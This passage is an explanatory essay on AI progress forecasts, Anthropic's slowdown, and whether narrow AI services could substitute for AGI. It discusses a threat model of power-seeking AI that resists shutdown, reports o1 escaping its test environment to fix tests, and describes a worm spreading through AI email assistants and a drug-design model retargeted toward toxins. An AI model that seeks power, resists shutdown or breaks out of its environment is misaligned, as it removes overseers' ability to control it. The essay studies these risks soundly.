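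### How the forecasts fared

Progress since that conversation has been faster than most people expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it scored 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, AI researchers' median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open mathematics problem was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

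Forecasters did better over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median forecasts for several tests with the results at the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The one large miss was on a test of hacking skills, where AI beat the median forecast by 20 percentage points.

Mathematics is a weak test of Narayanan's speed limit, because a model can practise it without customers and a failed proof harms nobody. Revenue is a better test of adoption. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion by July. So customers were buying AI faster than expected, and disappointing sales had not given investors a reason to slow down. But Todd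 found no large effects on GDP or employment, as most forecasters, including Todd, had predicted.

In their 2025 conversation, Cotra asked Narayanan whether his view would change if a general personal assistant arrived in 2025 or 2026 that could send emails and book flights well enough for people to want to use it. Narayanan agreed that this would be a big shift. By late 2026 Anthropic's Cowork was doing office tasks for people who don't write code, though large companies still checked most of their agents' decisions. This partly supports Cotra's view. Driving fits Narayanan's account better, since Waymo still tests its cars in each new city, even after hundreds of millions of driverless miles.

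### What Anthropic's delay gains

Anthropic's deliberate slowdown gives some idea of how much a company's restraint can achieve. Parekh reports that the company postponed pretraining its next model, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that this delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though it thinks that figure is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

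The estimate is small partly because Anthropic's other research continues. Todd lists four sources of recent progress: pretraining, reinforcement learning, more computing time for each answer, and better software around the model. Anthropic postponed only a pretraining run, and its researchers can use the six weeks to improve the methods for that run. Research computing is growing fourfold a year, so permanently moving about 1% of it to customers would cause the same delay of two to three days.

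Lifland wants a much longer pause, and a low estimate of the delay supports his case. The estimate also comes from a model with many uncertain inputs. But even if the true delay were five times the estimate, it would be about two weeks.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effect on when superintelligence arrives. Lifland's estimates cover two earlier milestones.

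| Wait before each new model can help with research | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days (60 to 90 in Lifland's estimates) | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later |

These waits delay AGI more than the six-week postponement does because they apply to every new model. Each model starts helping with research later, which delays the next one. But researchers can still use the previous model, which is only slightly worse, so the total delay is less than the sum of the waits. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes that six more generations of models remain. On that assumption, the total delay would be only 84 days even if all research stopped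 during each 14-day wait.

### Why one firm's restraint does so little

AGI arrives when the first developer builds it, so a pause by the leader directly delays its arrival by at most the leader's lead over the runner-up. If the leader is two months ahead and stops for a year, the runner-up reaches AGI two months after the leader would have. A pause by the developer in third place has no direct effect on the date. This helps to explain why the field lost so little time when Character.AI and similar companies gave up training frontier models.

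A pause can also help rivals, who may hire the pausing company's impatient researchers or rent the computing power it no longer needs. But rivals that copy the leader's methods would have less to copy, and any that were moving fast only to keep up may slow down.

The limit changes if others slow down as well. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support international work on ways to control the pace. In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for slower progress. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed within a day, according to Parekh's *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'* (2026). Agreeing in public is much easier than postponing a training run. Even if every American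 developer slowed down, the delay would still depend on America's lead over China, which Lifland considers far too short for the many years of slowdown he wants.

Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement. That suggests shareholders will accept a short delay, but it is poor evidence of how they would react to a delay that lost the company its lead.

### What limited deployments leave out

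People who judge how close AGI is by what companies let AI do can be badly wrong. A shop's records of its refund agent, for example, don't show what else the underlying model can do. Davidson warns that economic measures lag behind capabilities, and that economic signs may appear only long after developers have built dangerous systems. Physical bottlenecks add to this lag. In Davidson's growth model, even unlimited cognitive work raises GDP only about fourfold until technology improves or people build more physical capital.

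Customers also see only what models can do on tight budgets. For one hard problem, a developer can give a model 100 times as much computing power as a customer would pay for. Under the formula in *GATE*, this can improve the model's abilities as much as training it with 10 or more times as much computing power.

It would also be a mistake to judge progress toward AGI by the number of driverless trucks working in specially prepared mines, though that number is a good measure of demand for automation.

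Cotra proposed looking for evidence inside the AI companies instead, in trials of how much AI speeds up their staff and records of which decisions they leave to it. If AI systems there were leading teams, handling purchases and moving large sums of money, the outside world might have little warning of what was coming. Narayanan said such evidence would substantially change his views, and he supported requiring companies to disclose it.

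## Effects on risk

Delaying AGI makes people safer only if the systems they use in the meantime are less dangerous, or if they use the time to prepare. Narrow systems can do harm, as when a driverless truck hits someone or a customer tricks an AI refund agent into paying out, but people can switch them off. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) concerns systems that would try to stop people from switching them off. An AI with the wrong objective might try to gain money, computing power or influence, because these help with almost any objective.

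Carlsmith's worry applies to systems with three properties: they outperform the best people at work that brings power, such as hacking or military strategy; they make and carry out plans; and they understand what they would gain from power over people. A self-driving mine truck plans its route but has neither of the other two properties. Staying with narrow systems therefore reduces the risk of losing control of AI more than it reduces the risk of accidents or deliberate misuse. In 2021 Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe from loss of control by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later at more than 10%, while stressing how unstable such estimates are.

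### Bounded services in place of AGI

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that people could get what they want from AGI without building an AGI agent. He proposed a large collection of AI services, each with a bounded task. A translation service, for example, might know more chemistry and history than any person but use that knowledge only to translate. Larger jobs would combine several services. In a drug project, for instance, one service might suggest molecules, another predict their side effects and a third check the predictions for mistakes, while people chose which molecules to test.

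In Drexler's account, some AI services would develop new ones by clarifying what a customer wanted, then building, testing and upgrading a system. The collection of services could grow until it covered everything an AGI could do, and it could speed up AI research without any system rewriting itself. Drexler concluded that AGI agents would "offer no compelling value", since they would be harder to build and do nothing extra. If he is right, narrow products could satisfy the demand for AGI before anyone builds it.

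Services would also give engineers more ways to prevent harm. They could test each component separately, have competing systems check one another's work, and stop finished products from changing themselves. But Drexler acknowledged that criminals could use services too, as could anyone who wanted to build a dangerous agent. He saw no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents, and he thought AGI would probably arrive unless people prevented it, because so many people want to build it.

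### Why developers may still build agents

The best-known case against passive AI, Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), is older than Drexler's report. Gwern wrote it in response to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who had proposed "tool AI". Such a system would work out the best action and show it to a person, as Google Maps does with routes, instead of carrying it out.

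Gwern replied that a person who approves every action becomes a bottleneck, so in high-speed financial trading a competitor gains by removing the person. The person may also stop being useful. In chess contests where people teamed up with programs, the programs improved until people were losing games through slips such as clicking on the wrong square.

Drexler accepted that the need for speed would push people to hand over tactical decisions in markets and on battlefields, but thought speed mattered much less for strategy. Suppose a company spends 98 days preparing a takeover bid and its directors spend two days reviewing it. Removing the review would save only 2% of the time. If AI cut the preparation to one day, the same review would take two-thirds of the time. The pressure to remove people could therefore spread to strategic decisions as the rest of the work speeds up.

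Gwern also argues that systems learn faster when they choose their own information. Suppose a chemist knows that a compound breaks down somewhere between 0 and 1,024 degrees and wants to find the temperature to within one degree. Testing random temperatures would take roughly a thousand attempts. A system that chose each temperature could halve the remaining range every time and finish in ten. AlphaGo gained in a similar way. It first learned from records of human games, then became better than any person by playing against itself and exploring positions missing from those records.

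An AI system that measures one temperature for a chemist needs no other goal, and it can work within a fixed budget. Drexler's services include agents of this kind. Gwern therefore makes a stronger case against purely passive tools than against agents with bounded tasks.

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo (2019) challenged the case for bounded agents. Ngo agreed that services would probably be able to replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI, but argued that powerful services are hard to make safe, while weaker ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a single agent. Some tasks are also hard to divide. To write about Drexler's ideas, for example, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of them in mind and revise it along the way, and couldn't see how separate services for understanding and writing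 would share that impression. It may also be more efficient to put abilities that many services need into one system.

Large language models have supported that last point. Drexler wrote in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* (2023) that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but that a single model could translate, summarise and write code. He acknowledged that this weakened his argument that general systems would be more complex than collections of services, and said that the development of AGI agents "seems likely". He added that general models are easy to adapt to particular jobs. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, still credits Drexler in the newsletter *Import AI 441* (2026) with foreseeing that people would first meet powerful AI as a set of services. Drexler thus seems to have been right that customers would buy AI as services, but wrong that developers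 would build those services from specialised systems.

Carlsmith gives three reasons to expect systems that plan and understand power, even if many valuable tasks don't need them. One is that such systems are useful, because running a business or a series of experiments means choosing actions by their likely effects, often with little chance for trial and error.

Development costs can also favor general systems. For tasks with little training data, it may be cheaper to train one general planner and adapt it than to build a system for each task. Carlsmith compares this to flammable tables. Buyers may not want a table that burns, but if wood is the cheapest material, carpenters have an incentive to use it.

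Planning could also appear as a by-product of training for something else, such as predicting text. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes how OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix tests that were not working. This shows a model taking an unexpected route to an assigned goal, but it is weaker evidence that the model had goals of its own.

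Carlsmith gives usefulness the most weight, and would be considerably reassured to find that other systems could do the same work equally well. That remains possible, because people have often wrongly assumed that AI needs the same abilities a person uses for a task.

### Three proposals to stop short of AGI

Aguirre would prohibit systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy until developers can guarantee that the systems are secure, but would allow systems with one or two of these properties. A driverless car would be legal because it can only drive. AlphaFold would also be legal because it only predicts the shapes of proteins and does not act alone. Keep The Future Human, the essay's website, proposes tracking large-scale computing, capping how much developers can use, and making them strictly liable for harm from the riskiest systems. Aguirre's suggested cap for training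 was 10^27 calculations. Keep The Future Human argues that tools can provide almost everything people want from AGI.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for work on deep learning, and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" in 2025. It would explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals. One part would develop theories from data, and another would use them to estimate the probability of each answer. For example, it might give one theory of a drug's effects a 70% probability and a rival theory 30%. If the first predicts a 1% chance of serious harm and the second predicts 20%, the combined estimate is 6.7%, compared with 1% from the likelier theory alone.

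Bengio and colleagues also want a Scientist AI to check other systems' actions and block any whose estimated chance of harm is too high. They expect people to keep much of the economic benefit because such a system could speed up research in medicine and other sciences. They recommend this path to developers and governments as an alternative to building superhuman agents.

*A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) argues for specialised models on security and engineering grounds, but does not propose a ban. A model that learns from a huge variety of web pages gives attackers more places to hide malicious data. Specialised components are easier to test, and each needs access only to the information its job requires. El-Mhamdi and colleagues also object that the European Union's AI Act restricts some specialised models more than general ones,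 which they compare to letting a family doctor operate on an eye more freely than an eye specialist.

They expect specialisation to raise output, as the division of labour did in Adam Smith's pin factory. The usual objections to such work, boredom and loss of purpose, don't apply to machines. They acknowledge that generality has a statistical advantage, because learning from several datasets together can reduce the average error across them. But they point out that this can take more computing power and that the combined data is easier to poison.

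| Proposal | What it would restrict | What it would allow | Why the benefits might survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool AI | Systems that are highly intelligent, general and autonomous, and training above a computing cap | Systems with one or two of the three properties | Tools can do nearly everything people want |
| Scientist AI | No specific ban, but advises against superhuman agents | Systems that explain and predict, including very capable ones | Faster research, plus checks on other AI |
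| Specialised systems | No ban, but favours limited access and clear specifications | Large models that offer users a few well-defined services | Division of labour and fewer security failures |

How much people would lose under the first two proposals depends on how much valuable work needs a general system to act alone. A medical researcher might lose little by approving each experiment. A company that wanted to run thousands of projects without managers would lose much more and have more reason to seek an exception.

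### Can a rule identify a narrow system?

A shop's refund agent and an unrestricted office agent may run on the same model. El-Mhamdi and colleagues would call the refund agent specialised because it offers outsiders only a few services, however large the model inside. An inspector can check limits on an agent's permissions, and these limits restrict what a dishonest customer can do. They protect people less well from the system's owner, because the shop can connect new tools in an afternoon. A thief who copied the model would have all its abilities.

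A computing cap applies to the model itself, so it is harder to evade by changing permissions, but it is a rough measure of generality. A giant model that only forecasts weather could exceed it. General models below the cap could also keep improving as training methods became more efficient. If efficiency tripled every year, a model trained at the cap three years from now would match one trained today with 27 times as much computing power. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap to hold capabilities steady.

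They could also test the model on work outside its stated purpose, with the usual restrictions removed. An invoice model that failed at everything else would be narrow in its abilities, unlike a general model that is merely restricted to invoices. Such tests need the developer's cooperation, and a failure might only mean that the testers prompted the model badly. A workable rule would probably need separate approvals for the model and for each use, much as ExxonMobil rates an agent's capability before setting its permissions.

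A Scientist AI, which only answers questions, raises the same difficulty. Someone could ask it which action would best achieve a goal, carry out the answer, report the result and ask again. A simple program could do this thousands of times a day, making the Scientist AI part of an agent. Keeping it non-agentic therefore requires controlling how people use it as well as how they train it.

### Can narrow systems add up to a general one?

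Carlsmith describes how separate systems could do a chief executive's planning. One generates plans, another predicts their effect on the company's earnings, a third predicts whether human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks. None of these systems is an agent on its own, but the company has deliberately combined them into one that makes and carries out plans to increase earnings.

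Whether a group of narrow AI services is safer than one general agent depends largely on what coordinates them. People could do some of the coordination and catch dangerous plans. Ngo expects companies to remove these people once they can no longer improve on the AI's advice, and then perhaps to give the whole system an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. Ngo also thinks that a service able to combine others for any new task would need broad knowledge and the ability to manage long projects. Such a service could be as dangerous as the AGI that the services were meant to replace.

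Approving each component separately would not show that the components are safe together. One hundred approved services can form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite research on a worm that could spread spam through AI email assistants. Each assistant had the narrow job of handling email, but the worm could spread because one assistant's output became another's input.

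There is less evidence that truly narrow systems can match a general one. The specialist agents that did well in Qi and colleagues' market all ran on the same general model, so the experiment showed that dividing work helps, but not that narrow models can combine into a general one. For now, regulators have more reason to watch the system that assigns the work, and the general model it probably runs on, than to watch every collection of simple tools.

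### Dangerous systems with one skill

A narrow system can also be dangerous by itself if its one skill can do harm. In an experiment published in 2022, researchers at the American company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals changed a drug-design program to seek toxicity instead of avoiding it. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers made none of them, and turning a design into a weapon would still have required materials and skill.

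Biology has come closer to a working product. In 2025 researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used models trained on DNA to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. The models' developers had excluded viruses that infect people, animals and plants from the training data. The researchers drew on the Evo 2 family, whose largest model took about 2 × 10^24 calculations to train. That is roughly 500 times fewer than Aguirre's cap, so the cap would not affect it.

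Cyber operations don't require a general AI system. At a DARPA contest in 2016, seven computer systems found and repaired software flaws without human help. Software that finds flaws in order to repair them can also help attackers.

Carlsmith's point that people can more easily contain systems that don't seek power is less reassuring for biological models, because switching off a model would not stop a virus that someone had already released. Restricting access to dangerous models and checking orders for synthetic DNA would reduce this risk whether the model was narrow or general, and a world that stayed with narrow systems would still need both.

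### More time, or a larger jump later

The benefit of a delay depends on how much safety work remains. Suppose researchers need between 0 and 20 more years to learn how to control AGI, with every length equally likely. If AGI is six years away, they have a 30% chance of being ready. A one-year delay would raise that to 35%, while a three-day delay would add about 0.04 percentage points. These figures assume that work continues at the same pace and that the results apply to the kind of AGI that is eventually built.

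Some evidence suggests that narrow uses of AI can help with safety. Drexler noted in 2023 that language models could already predict what people would approve of, and that developers were using feedback from AI to train other models to behave better. He had expected such services to help people manage more dangerous systems. But Ngo argued that technical researchers should still concentrate on superintelligent agents, because these would eventually overtake collections of services. If so, ten years spent making mine trucks and translation tools safer might do little to help control AGI. Nobody has measured how much a year of delay reduces the chance of a catastrophe.

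Delay could also make the eventual change more abrupt. *LLMs as a planning overhang*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that restricting agents while promoting language models as tools would build up planning ability that later agents could use. It says researchers will probably build agents anyway, and therefore considers the opposite policy of speeding up work on agents and slowing down work on planning tools, so that agents arrive when there is less unused planning ability for them to draw on.

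Suppose models become twice as capable every year by some measure. If companies loosen their limits each year, people have to adapt to one doubling at a time. If companies keep the same limits for five years and then remove them all, people face a 32-fold increase at once, with little experience of the stages in between.

Users already give Anthropic's models less independence than the models can handle, so some capability is going unused, but there is little evidence that it would come into use so suddenly. In March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, a programmer published Auto-GPT, which let the model set its own subtasks and use tools. It attracted enormous interest but often got stuck repeating itself, and making such agents reliable took years of further work. A much more capable model might need less of that work, so this experience is only a rough guide.

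The kind of narrow deployment also matters, because some kinds leave more general ability unused than others. Driverless mining trucks leave little unused, since their software can do hardly anything else. When a shop restricts a general model to refunds, the unused ability grows with each better model. A cap on training would slow that growth, but chips could still accumulate and researchers could still find better methods, and both could be used once the cap was lifted.

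Governments could reduce the danger of a sudden jump by lifting limits in stages and keeping the power to reverse the latest stage, as California did with Waymo's freeway driving. This is harder to do with a general model, because a regulator can't recall copies a developer has already released to the public.
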